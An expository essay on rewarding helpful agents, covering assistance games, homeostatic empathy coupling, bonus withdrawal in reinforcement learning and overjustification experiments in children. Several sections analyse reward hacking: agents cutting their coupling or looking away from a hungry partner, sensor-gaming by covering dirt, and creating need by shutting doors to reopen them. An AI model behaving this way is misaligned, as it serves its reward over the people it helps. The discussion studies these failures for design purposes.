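Suppose the recipient wants to go to either the kitchen or the garden, and the robot can open the door to one of them. It begins with a belief, which here is 50% for each. It also has a model of how she behaves given each goal, written $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$. She takes a step towards the garden. According to the model, she would do that 80% of the time if she wanted the garden and 20% of the time if she wanted the kitchen. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule,

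$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$$

and is now 80% sure of the garden.

It then looks for the action with the highest expected reward for her. Suppose the right door is worth 1 to her and the wrong one is worth $-2$, because the dog gets out. Before her step, opening the garden door had an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$, so it was better for the robot to wait. After her step, the expected reward is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, so opening the door is better than doing nothing. A full solution also accounts for future steps, including the value of what the robot could still find out, so it may be better to wait for another step or to ask her.

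With two goals this is easy to calculate, but real people have many possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$, based on the video game Minecraft. A human builds a house from a blueprint, and the assistant helps without seeing it. They share a reward of 1 whenever either player correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake.

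With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Its neural network takes the game so far and predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to try out possible continuations and pick an action.

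With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's placements and removals from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the human alone. With a more realistic simulated human, it built 26% and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tried it with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The broken block served as evidence about the blueprint, and nobody had to attach a penalty to it. (A payment from the recipient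 would be evidence too, though it might mislead.)

In one of their failed attempts to get the standard algorithm to build more, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Its share of the house rose from 2.2% to 3.5%. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by keeping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. A bonus for each door the robot opens has the same flaw, because the robot gains by reaching the handle before she does. If the drive instead rewards the robot when she gets through the door, the robot receives the same reward whoever opens it.

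An assistance game's weak point is its model of how the recipient behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues first simulated humans as agents that maximise their reward. These agents finished 96% or 97% of a house within five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The models also predicted real people's actions badly. The human model that produced the best assistants combined planning with imitation of recordings from five people.

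People may also differ in whether they are trying to be understood. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes two players who can coordinate, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that the human then has an incentive to act informatively. But a robot that expects this can infer too much from an ordinary step. Suppose it believes that the recipient chooses her steps to signal her goal, so that a step towards the garden is 95% likely if she wants the garden and 5% likely if she wants the kitchen. After seeing that step, it is 95% sure she wants the garden. If she was just walking, as in the earlier example, it should be only 80% sure. When opening the wrong door reduces her reward by 5, the robot values opening the garden door at 0.70, but the correct value is −0.20.

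A robot can mistakenly take a human's actions at face value when the human is teaching, or expect teaching when the human is not. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that the robot does better under the first mistake than the second whenever the two share a reward.

In an assistance game, the robot may not have access to the true reward during the add-and-remove test. In simulation, the program has the blueprint and can compute that reward, but in a real house only the person knows $\theta$. A robot that keeps learning there, as the test requires, has to learn from its own estimate of the person's reward. Its drive can therefore change when its belief about $\theta$ changes, even though the reward function stays the same.

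### Sharing the recipient's internal state

The recipient's well-being can also affect the helper's reward through something like a shared body. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, and again in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simulated agents that had to keep their energy near a set level. Each agent has a deficit $D$, which grows as its energy moves away from that level. (Their own word for $D$ is "drive".) The reward is the reduction in the deficit from one step to the next, multiplied by a constant:

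$$r_{t+1} = \kappa\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Their simplest environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, who can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and it stays there until it eats. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

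Yoshida and Man compared agents with different access to the partner's state. An observing agent receives the partner's energy level as an extra input, but its reward depends only on its own energy. A coupled agent has the partner's deficit added to its own, with a weight $w$ of 0.5:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

A third kind of agent was coupled and could also observe, and a fourth had neither.

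In this environment, seeing that the partner is hungry is not enough to make passing food worthwhile for the helper. The deficit is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of 2.94. When the helper's energy is high and the partner's is low, the helper is certain to stay high if it eats. If it passes the food instead, it runs a 10% risk of becoming low, an expected loss of 0.29 before scaling. An uncoupled helper gets nothing in return, while a coupled helper gains half of the partner's 2.94 improvement, or 1.47. On this one-step calculation, any coupling weight above 0.1 would have been enough to favor passing.

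The simulations gave the same result. Across 20 runs of each kind, agents without coupling rarely passed food, and the episodes stayed short. Coupled agents kept both energy levels up for long episodes. Those that could not see the partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could passed it more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

The observing agent had an indirect reason to feed its partner, since the partner's starvation ended the episode for both. But its reward came from reducing its own deficit. A well-fed agent has little deficit left to reduce, so it loses almost no reward if the episode ends early.

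Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments. In the first, the helper had to fetch food from one end of a five-cell corridor and carry it to a partner stuck at the opposite end. In the second, both agents moved freely on a two-dimensional field, but an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until its partner fed it. Accidents also sometimes immobilised an agent. Coupled agents fetched food for a stranded partner and got it moving again. Observing agents did not learn to help in either environment.

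In all these runs, the simulator gave the helper its partner's true energy level. The 2025 experiments also tested a setup closer to what an animal or a robot would face, in which each agent displayed an expression, a list of five numbers computed from its energy. The helper learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the corridor over 20 runs. It gives two figures where Yoshida and Man fed the expression to the observing agent in two different forms.

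| How the partner's state reached the helper | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

An agent in the corridor loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when its energy reaches −1. If it starts at the set level of 0 and never eats, it survives for 333 steps. So the partners of observing agents survived about as long as they would have if nobody had fed them.

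The results in the untrained column are harder to explain. The helpers there read their partner's expressions with a random network, and the coupled ones still kept the pair alive much longer than observers did, though the results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man had not expected this. They suggest it may have to do with energy being continuous in the corridor, and call for more experiments. The result at least means that a helper can feed its partner without an accurate picture of the partner's state.

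The finding that help arose only with coupling is solid within these environments, but it is less surprising than it may sound. If we put the coupled deficit into the reward formula, we get

$$r_{t+1} = \kappa\,(D_{\text{self},t} - D_{\text{self},t+1}) + w\,\kappa\,(D_{\text{partner},t} - D_{\text{partner},t+1})$$

The first term is the helper's own reward, and the second is half the reward the partner would receive. Ullman and colleagues use the same kind of weighted recipient reward, but for a flower instead of hunger. The experiments therefore compare agents that have a reason to help and agents that have almost none.

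### Helping to relieve one's own distress

A coupled agent feeds its partner because doing so reduces its own deficit, so one can object that it is helping itself. Many people would say the same of a man who gives money to a beggar because the sight of the beggar upsets him, since he might have crossed the road if he had noticed the beggar sooner.

Every reinforcement learning agent acts to increase its own reward, so calling an agent selfish for doing so would not distinguish it from any other, including a robot rewarded for the recipient's success. It is more useful to ask which changes in the world raise the agent's reward. In the food-sharing environment, the helper can reduce the part of its deficit that comes from the partner only by feeding the partner, so an agent that cares about the partner and one that only wants relief would behave identically there.

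They would behave differently if the helper had a third action that permanently cut the coupling. When the partner is low, half of its deficit of 3.00 counts against the helper, so cutting the coupling brings a gain of 1.50. Passing food brings 1.47, takes just as long, and has to be repeated whenever the partner gets hungry again. A helper that learns from the rewards it receives should therefore learn to cut the coupling, after which it has no reason to feed the partner. This is a prediction from the formula, since Yoshida and Man gave their agents no such action.

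The prediction depends on how the helper makes decisions. If the helper plans ahead and scores each imagined future with its present reward formula, which includes the coupling, it would count the partner's hunger after the coupling is cut as well as before, so it would gain nothing by cutting it.

Looking away is a milder form of escape, available to any robot that can turn its camera. Suppose the partner in the corridor has an energy of −0.6. Its deficit is the square of that, 0.36, and half of the deficit counts against the helper. With the scaling constant of 100 that Yoshida and Man used, that half is worth 18 units of reward. If the helper's estimate of the partner's energy goes to 0 when it can't see the partner, turning away earns all 18 at once. To feed the partner, the helper first has to carry food down the corridor, and one piece raises the partner's energy to −0.5 and earns only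 5.5. The helper would lose the 18 units if it looked back, so the reward also discourages it from doing that.

A designer can remove the incentive to look away by basing the helper's drive on an estimate of the partner's energy that the helper keeps when the partner is out of view. If the estimate stays at −0.6 when the helper turns away, then falls by 0.003 per step as the partner's real energy does, looking away earns no reward. The deficit keeps growing, and the helper can reduce it only by bringing food.

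The incentive to escape also depends on whether the drive penalizes bad states or rewards good ones. A coupled agent loses reward when its partner gets worse and can at best bring the shared deficit back to zero, so it does as well with no partner as with a contented one. A robot whose reward is a positive multiple of the recipient's success gets no reward from her if it stops registering how she is doing, so it has a reason to stay connected. However, it would also gain by registering successes that never happened.

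Whether a coupled agent counts as other-regarding therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its formula. In Yoshida and Man's environments, it does count in the sense that matters to the partner, because only the partner's actual recovery relieves the agent. If the agent could cut the coupling or interfere with the camera, the same formula would produce an agent that abandons its partner. Sanyal's experiment can't show which kind of helper he had, because he cut the connection himself, and both kinds would stop helping after that. A better test would let the helper cut the connection and see whether it does.

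## Why a fixed sum of drive and bonus should recover

If the household robot's reward is a fixed sum of its drive and the bonus, there is a simple argument that it should go back to opening doors as it did before the month of bonuses. An agent's best behaviour depends on its reward and the world it acts in. Once the bonus stops, both are the same as before it started, so the same behaviour is best again.

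To make this precise, we can write the robot's reward as

$$R = R_{\text{own}} + w D + b B$$

Here $R_{\text{own}}$ is the reward for the robot's own work, such as cleaning, $D$ is the drive and $w$ is its weight. $B$ is 1 when the robot does something that earns the helping bonus and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the size of the bonus. Du and colleagues used a reward of the same form without the last term. The bonus size $b$ is zero both before and after the month, so the reward function after the month is identical to the original one.

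A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. The optimal policies depend only on the reward function, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the discount factor, not on the agent's history. So the policies that were optimal before the month are optimal after it, whatever the robot did or earned in between.

Several policies can tie for best, and we can't tell from the argument which one the robot will return to. If two doors lead to the kitchen equally well, it might open the left one before the month and the right one afterwards.

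### The four premises

The argument relies on four premises:

1. The combination rule leaves the drive's weight alone.
2. The drive doesn't depend on anything that the bonus changed.
3. The helper relearns from the reward it currently receives.
4. The world, including the recipient, is as it was before the bonus.

The drive's weight matters because the drive competes with other rewards. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 from its drive for opening a door, but could earn 0.4 by spending the same time on its own work. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, multiplying a whole reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, so if both rewards are halved, the robot should still open the door. But if the combination rule halves only the drive's weight, the reward for opening the door falls to 0.3, and the robot should do its own work instead. In this example, the same happens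 whenever the drive's weight is cut by more than a third.

The premise that the drive stays fixed would be trivial for many ordinary task rewards. Aubret and colleagues describe extrinsic reward as the result of a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. But according to *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent's intrinsic reward may draw on its internal representations and its model of the world, both of which change as it learns. Such a drive might assign 0.6 to opening a certain door before the month and 0.5 to opening it in the same circumstances afterwards.

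This differs from a drive that gives less reward because circumstances have changed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes this distinction for added rewards in general, separating a rule whose parameters change during training from a fixed rule whose input changes. If the recipient has started leaving her doors ajar, for example, the premise that fails is the one about the world.

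The premise about relearning is needed because the argument only identifies the best policies, and a robot that no longer learns won't switch to them.

If all four premises are true, the original behaviour is optimal again, and a helper that learns well enough will return to it. If a bonus makes a helper worse in the long run, at least one premise must be false for that helper, and a researcher can check them one at a time.

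### An example in numbers

Suppose the robot repeatedly chooses between opening a door for the recipient, which earns 0.6 from its drive, and doing its own work, which earns 0.4. For a month, the manufacturer adds a bonus of 1 for each door it opens. As before, each choice is a separate episode, so the robot's value estimate for an action settles at that action's reward.

Before the month, the estimates are 0.6 for helping and 0.4 for its own work. During the month, the estimate for helping rises to 1.6. Then the bonus stops. With a step size of 0.1 again, the gap between the estimate and the 0.6 that helping now earns starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth with each act, so after $n$ unbonused acts the estimate is

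$$Q_{\text{help}} = 0.6 + 0.9^n$$

This approaches 0.6 from above, so it never gets near 0.4. A robot that always picks the action with the higher estimate will therefore open the door every time before, during and after the bonus, and an observer counting opened doors would see no effect.

Most learning agents leave something to chance so that they keep trying different actions. One common method, which Yuan describes under the name of Boltzmann exploration and which many researchers call softmax, makes an action more likely the higher its estimate:

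$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{e^{Q_{\text{help}}/\tau}}{e^{Q_{\text{help}}/\tau} + e^{Q_{\text{own}}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the estimates affect the robot's choice. At a high temperature the robot chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate. The table shows the results for $\tau = 0.2$.

| Moment | Estimate for helping | Chance of helping |
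|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 0.60 | 73% |
| End of the month with the bonus | 1.60 | 99.8% |
| After 10 acts without the bonus | 0.95 | 94% |
| After 20 | 0.72 | 83% |
| After 30 | 0.64 | 77% |
| After 50 | 0.61 | 74% |

These figures are calculated from the update rule, not measured. They imply that, for a while, the robot will help more than a control robot that never had the bonus, which is the reverse of undermining. Over the first 100 choices after the bonus ends, it should open the door about 79 times on average, compared with 73 for the control. Each robot's count would typically vary by about four by chance, so a researcher comparing a single pair of robots could easily miss this difference.

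The robot corrects its estimate quickly because the bonus left the estimate too high. The robot often chooses an action it overestimates, and each time it does, the estimate falls. An estimate that is too low can last much longer, because the robot has little reason to try the action.

Recovery means a return to the earlier level of helping, even if that level was low. If the drive had been worth only 0.3 per door, the robot would have helped 38% of the time at the start. The bonus would have raised this to almost 99%, and it would have fallen back to 38% once the bonus ended. A manufacturer could not use a month of bonuses to instil a lasting habit of helping.

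### Token helping

In the example, the bonus rewards the same act as the drive. In practice, a manufacturer can give a bonus only for something it can detect, which may not be what the recipient needs.

Suppose the manufacturer has fitted its sensor only to the door of a cupboard the recipient seldom uses. Opening the cupboard gives her slightly more freedom, so it earns 0.1 from the drive, plus the bonus of 1. Opening the kitchen door, which has no sensor, still earns 0.6 from the drive and no bonus. During the month, a robot that picks the highest estimate will therefore open the cupboard for 1.1 and leave the kitchen door shut. This is token helping, in which an act earns the bonus but does little for the recipient.

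Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, describe the same problem for sums of rewards in general. They added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations to the score in a video game. The policy that maximises this sum may not maximise the score. In their example, an agent follows a corridor full of unfamiliar places and misses the points elsewhere on the map. In actual games, the bonus helped a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are hard to find, but reduced the score in *James Bond*.

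A bonus causes this kind of trouble only when it reverses a ranking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean three rooms. The true reward counts every room equally, but a simplified one counts only the attic. The simplified reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the true reward ranks cleaning both other rooms higher. In our example, the drive favours the kitchen door over the cupboard by 0.5. A bonus of 0.3 for the cupboard would leave that order unchanged, but any bonus above 0.5 would reverse it.

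In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent learned such a shortcut. On a grid with four patches of dirt, the agent could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, so covering a patch counted as much as cleaning it. After 500 practice episodes, the agent reached a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24 without putting any dirt in the bin. A second agent, trained with a penalty for covering dirt or still carrying it at the end, got the same sensor score, used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches to the bin. But it also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference. Osei used only one grid layout.

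Osei's cleaning agent has no drive, so nothing would bring it back to actual cleaning if the sensor reward stopped. Our robot's drive favours the kitchen door throughout. After the bonus ends, the robot's estimate for opening the cupboard falls towards 0.1 each time it opens it. The estimate is 0.63 after six openings and 0.58 after seven, which is below the 0.6 for the kitchen door, so the robot switches back to the door.

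This assumes that the robot's estimate for the kitchen door is still right. It would be if the robot kept its estimates in a simple table, because an entry doesn't change while the robot isn't using it. With a neural network, the estimate could have changed, because training the network on one action can alter its estimates for others.

Token helping also reverses the prediction about the period just after the bonus. With the softmax rule and the same temperature, a robot with all three options opens the kitchen door 69% of the time before the bonus and only 7% by the end of the month. When the bonus stops, the robot is therefore far below a control robot, which is still at 69%. Its rate climbs back as its estimate for the cupboard falls, reaching 66% after 20 cupboard openings without a bonus.

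So for a while this robot gives less useful help than one that never had a bonus, even though all four premises are true. A researcher who stopped counting after the first few choices would report an undermining effect. The shortfall is evidence against the recovery argument only if it lasts after the robot has had time to correct its estimates. A researcher who counted cupboard doors as help would wrongly conclude that the bonus had greatly increased helping while it lasted.

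### Manufacturing a need

Even a bonus for the right act can cause trouble if the helper controls how often the act is needed. A robot that earns a bonus for each door it opens can shut a door and open it again to earn another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a similar example, in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward".

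Whether the robot gains by shutting and reopening the door depends on how much reward the drive subtracts for shutting it. Suppose the drive gives 0.6 for opening the door and subtracts 0.6 for shutting it, which would be reasonable for a drive based on the recipient's freedom. Shutting and reopening the door then yields a net reward of 0 from the drive and 1 from the bonus, while the robot's own work would yield 0.8 over the same two steps. So, ignoring discounting, the robot does better by shutting and reopening the door repeatedly, which leaves the recipient shut in half the time. Once the bonus stops, those two steps yield a total of 0, and the robot does better by doing its own work again.

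The drive would itself encourage this behaviour if it rewarded improvements but did not penalise making things worse. Shutting and reopening the door would then earn 0.6 without any bonus, which is less than 0.8 but more than a robot with no other work could get otherwise. Withdrawing the bonus would not stop that robot, because the fault would be in its drive. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents avoid this problem because their drive subtracts reward when the partner's deficit grows.

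Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a one-sided bonus of this kind on a navigation task. The agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava. It earned a task reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal, and a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell. Moving away carried no penalty, so the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth between two cells, for a discounted total of up to about 2.

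None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and in almost every test episode the agent went round in a loop. In another condition, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same distances but also penalized the agent for moving away, and 17 of those 20 runs learned to reach the goal at least some of the time. These experiments had no recipient, but the incentive is the same as for the robot at the door.

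Charging for every step backwards is the idea behind potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. When we add up the discounted bonuses along any path, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out. In the long run only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy.

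For the robot, let the potential be 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut, and let the discount factor be 0.99. The bonus then adds 0.99 to the reward when the robot opens the door, subtracts 1 when it shuts the door, and subtracts 0.01 for each step the door stays open. If the robot opens the door and never shuts it, the later subtractions, after discounting, exactly cancel the initial 0.99. The robot therefore gains nothing from the bonus, whether it opens the door once or opens and shuts it repeatedly. A bonus of this form gives it no incentive to create a need, but also can't make more help worthwhile than the drive already does.

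Such a bonus can still affect how the robot learns. According to Bahrpeyma's review, Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a simple Q-learner with a potential-based bonus learns in the same way as one that has no bonus but starts with value estimates higher by the amount of the potential. The bonus thus works like an initial guess, which can be good or bad. The equivalence holds when the estimates are stored in a table and the learner uses certain rules for choosing actions. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks.

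### Speed and harm

The recovery argument says which policies are best after the bonus ends. It doesn't say how long the helper will take to find them.

In the example with one door, the recovery time depends mostly on the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for helping comes within 0.05 of its original value after 29 acts without the bonus. With a step size of 0.01, it takes 299 acts. The size of the bonus matters much less, because the gap shrinks by a constant fraction with each act. At a step size of 0.1, a bonus of 10 instead of 1 raises the number of acts from 29 to 51. Once the estimate has settled, the length of the bonus period hardly matters, so a year of bonuses should take no longer to wear off than a month of them. These predictions apply to a helper with a table of estimates and fixed rewards. A helper that uses a neural network may behave quite differently.

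Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how much learning can differ even when the optimal policies are essentially the same. Besides the straight-line potential, they tested one based on the shortest walkable path to the goal. In theory, neither potential should change the best behaviour, apart from a small effect of the time limit. On the lava task, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with no bonus, but agents with the straight-line potential did not.

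The shortest-path potential did worse on a version of the task with a wall instead of lava. When the agents could see only a five-by-five patch of the grid, three of ten runs with this potential never learned the task, though all ten runs without a bonus did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, found that it didn't account for the failures, and left the cause open. These failures happened while the bonus was in force, so they don't show how a helper would fare after losing one. But they show that an agent can fail to find an optimal policy even though that policy would still earn the most reward.

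The argument also doesn't rule out harm in the meantime. During the first 500,000 training steps on the lava task, agents that saw a seven-by-seven patch died in 23% of episodes without a bonus and in 53% with the straight-line potential. The potential was zero in the lava, because it must be zero in any state that ends an episode to keep the optimal policies the same. It was negative everywhere else, so an agent halfway to the goal got a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. The total bonus over an episode was the same whether the agent died or reached the goal, so dying was never the best policy, but an inexperienced agent hadn't yet learned that.

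The recipient in the house can suffer a similar loss. If the robot uses all 1,000 of its opportunities to help that month on the cupboard, it earns 100 from its drive instead of 600. It returns to the kitchen door after seven more cupboard openings, but the recipient has already gone a month without its help there.

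## Children and adults who were paid and then not paid

*Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) reports an experiment that closely resembles the add-and-remove test. After the rewards stopped, toddlers who had received them helped less than toddlers who never had. If a bonus rewards the right act and then stops, a helper that learns from a fixed sum of rewards should instead help at least as much as a control helper that never received the bonus.

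### Toddlers and a toy cube

An experimenter at a desk dropped a pen or a ball of paper, as if by accident, and tried to reach it but couldn't. The child could help by handing it back. With some children, chosen at random, she held out a toy cube, which worked a jingling machine, as she reached. If they helped, she gave them the cube and said, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised other children for helping. The rest were the neutral group, and when they helped, she took the object without a word and went on with her work.

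The 36 children who helped five times, 12 in each group and all about 20 months old, went on to the test. The experimenter dropped objects in nine more trials and gave no cubes or praise. In pilot runs the children had helped nearly every time, so the test added a distraction, a toy instrument with lights and melodies in the far corner of the room. In about three quarters of the trials, the child was busy with it until just before the object fell.

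Children who had earned cubes helped in 53% of these trials, compared with 81% for the praised children and 89% for the neutral group. The cube group helped significantly less than both of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. The neutral group served as the control, so this is undermining in the strict sense. The cubes had not increased helping while they were on offer either, since all three groups had needed about six trials to help five times.

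The effect appears large, but its size is uncertain. From the published averages and test statistic, we estimate that the gap of 36 percentage points between the cube group and the neutral group is about 1.3 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13 to 59 points. Only two of the 36 children stopped helping altogether, and both were in the cube group. The other ten in that group must have helped in about 64% of trials on average, so those two children account for nearly a third of the gap.

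The sample also contained only willing helpers. Another 18 children took part but never reached the test: eight would not leave their parent, five moved about freely but never helped, and five helped fewer than five times. Warneken and Tomasello note that rewards might do some good with children who are shy or not very inclined to help. The experiment ended with the ninth trial, so we don't know whether the children who had earned cubes were helping as usual again the next day.

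The experimenter who stopped paying was also the person who needed help, so a child who didn't pick up the experimenter's pen may have become less willing to help in general, or may have been annoyed with her in particular.

### Sharing with a puppet

Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tried to separate these possibilities in two studies, each with 48 three-year-olds in three groups of 16. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release four marbles. Three rolled to the child and one to the puppet. The child could make the split equal by giving the puppet one marble, but both players were collecting marbles to win a game, so sharing meant giving up a marble that would have helped the child win.

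In the first study, the puppet offered a small gift, such as a balloon, for each shared marble, praised the child for sharing, or did neither. Only children who shared in all three of these trials continued. The puppet then told the children who had received gifts that there would be no more, although the box was visibly full. These children shared fewer marbles than either of the other groups. In a new game, the experimenter handed three dice to the child and one to the puppet. Few children shared dice, and none of those who had received gifts did, even though nobody had ever rewarded them for sharing dice.

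In the second study, the experimenter paid for the marbles and then left the room during the marble and dice tests. The puppet had never given anything and behaved the same way towards every child, so the children had no reason to punish it. The difference in marbles was now smaller and just short of statistical significance, but the difference in dice was significant. In a last test, children could give away some of their six stickers. Those who had received gifts gave about as many as the others but needed more prompting first, with an average of 2.9 prompts compared with 1.3 for the neutral group and 0.9 for the praised children.

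Resentment of the puppet therefore can't fully explain the effect. It may have contributed in the first study, though a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two studies. When Ulber and colleagues pooled all 96 children, those who had received gifts clearly shared fewer marbles and dice than those in the other groups.

### Children who kept helping

In *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, a thesis at the University of Antioquia in Colombia, Zapata Ramírez (2024) repeated the toddler experiment with 51 four-year-olds, using toy money as the reward. All 18 children who had received it helped in all nine test trials, as did 13 of the 14 praised children and 15 of the 16 in the neutral group who reached the test. These results contrast with the original study, as the thesis's discussion states, although the Spanish abstract describes them as in line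 with it.

This result is weaker evidence against undermining than a perfect score suggests. Nearly all the children helped every time, so the task was easy enough that they could have picked up a clothes peg even if they wanted to help much less. We also can't tell whether they cared about the toy money, because nearly all of them helped promptly from the start, with or without it. Zapata Ramírez suggests that age may matter, since four-year-olds have learned social norms about helping that toddlers haven't.

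Upbringing may matter too. The thesis reports a 1989 study by Richard Fabes and others in which schoolchildren sorted coloured paper for children in hospital. Rewards reduced later sorting mainly among children whose mothers approved of using rewards. If the mothers disapproved, rewarded and unrewarded children sorted about the same amount.

In another apparent counterexample, an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues, more four- and five-year-olds helped after adults promised them a reward. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* (Hao and Du, 2021) attributes the difference to timing, because Guttmann's team announced the reward beforehand, while the children in the other studies helped first and got it afterwards. But Warneken and Tomasello's experimenter held out the cube while she was still reaching, and Ulber and colleagues' puppet announced the reward before the child shared. The more important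 difference is that the children in Guttmann's experiment still expected a reward, and a bonus can increase helping while it is on offer even if children help less after it ends.

### The dispute over rewards in general

These experiments are part of a much older debate, mostly about puzzles, drawing and other activities that people do for fun. Edward Deci reported the undermining effect in 1971. Two years later, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found it in children aged three to five who liked drawing. Children who had drawn to get a promised reward later drew less than children who had expected nothing, but children who had received the same reward as a surprise did not draw less.

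In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the existing experiments and concluded that the harm from rewards was limited and easy to prevent. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies and reached the opposite conclusion. The table gives its results for rewards that depended on what people did. The effect size is the difference, in standard deviations, between rewarded and unrewarded people.

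| What people had to do for the reward | Effect on how much they later chose to do the activity | Effect on how interesting they said it was |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Finish it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Do it well | −0.28 | (not among the abstract's main figures) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person below about two thirds of the unrewarded group. This effect is modest, less than a third of our estimate for the toddlers. Statistically significant effects in small experiments tend to be overestimates, so the real effect on toddlers may well be smaller than 36 points.

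The effects on stated interest were smaller still. People did less of the activity but didn't report liking it much less. Questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of interest, or part of the drop in activity may have nothing to do with lost interest.

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed. Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, replied in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. The two sides disagree mainly about how widespread the harm is and how easily it can be avoided. For people, a reward is risky when it is tangible, expected and tied to an activity they already like. The manufacturer's payment per door is tangible, expected and tied to the activity, and a robot with a strong drive to open doors has something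 like an existing liking for it.

### Why payment might leave less behind

One explanation is that people work out their own motives from what they see themselves do. A child who hands over a pen and gets a cube may conclude that she did it for the cube. When the cubes stop, so does her reason. This is the original meaning of "overjustification": the act had a sufficient reason already, and the reward supplied one too many. (Some research on training AI systems from human feedback uses the word for something unrelated, a system that goes to needless expense to show its raters how well it has done.)

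If the child has changed how she sees herself, she should keep helping less until some other experience changes that view back. Praise should usually do little harm, because saying "that's really nice" supports the motive she already had. But a child who helped only for the praise should help less when it stops.

This explanation requires abstract reasoning about oneself, which would be hard for a 20-month-old. Warneken and Tomasello take their result as evidence that undermining can happen without such reasoning. They suggest that the children may simply have come to see helping as a means to something better.

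Deci and Ryan argue that people need to feel they act by their own choice, and that a reward with conditions feels like control. The activity would then become less satisfying, and it should stay that way after the payments end. People learn from praise that they are good at something, which should protect their motivation or even strengthen it. Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014) add in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* that payment for performance can make an activity seem like a business contract.

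The drop may instead come from disappointment at the missing reward. Suppose our robot compared each reward with what it had come to expect for the same act, and subtracted any shortfall from the act's value. After a month of bonuses, it expects 1.6 for opening a door and gets 0.6. Opening the door is then worth 0.6 minus a shortfall of 1, or −0.4, which is less than the 0.4 it gets for its own work. Once its expectation falls below 0.8, opening doors is the better choice again. If disappointment is the cause, the drop should wear off as expectations adjust, and advance warning that the bonus will end could prevent it.

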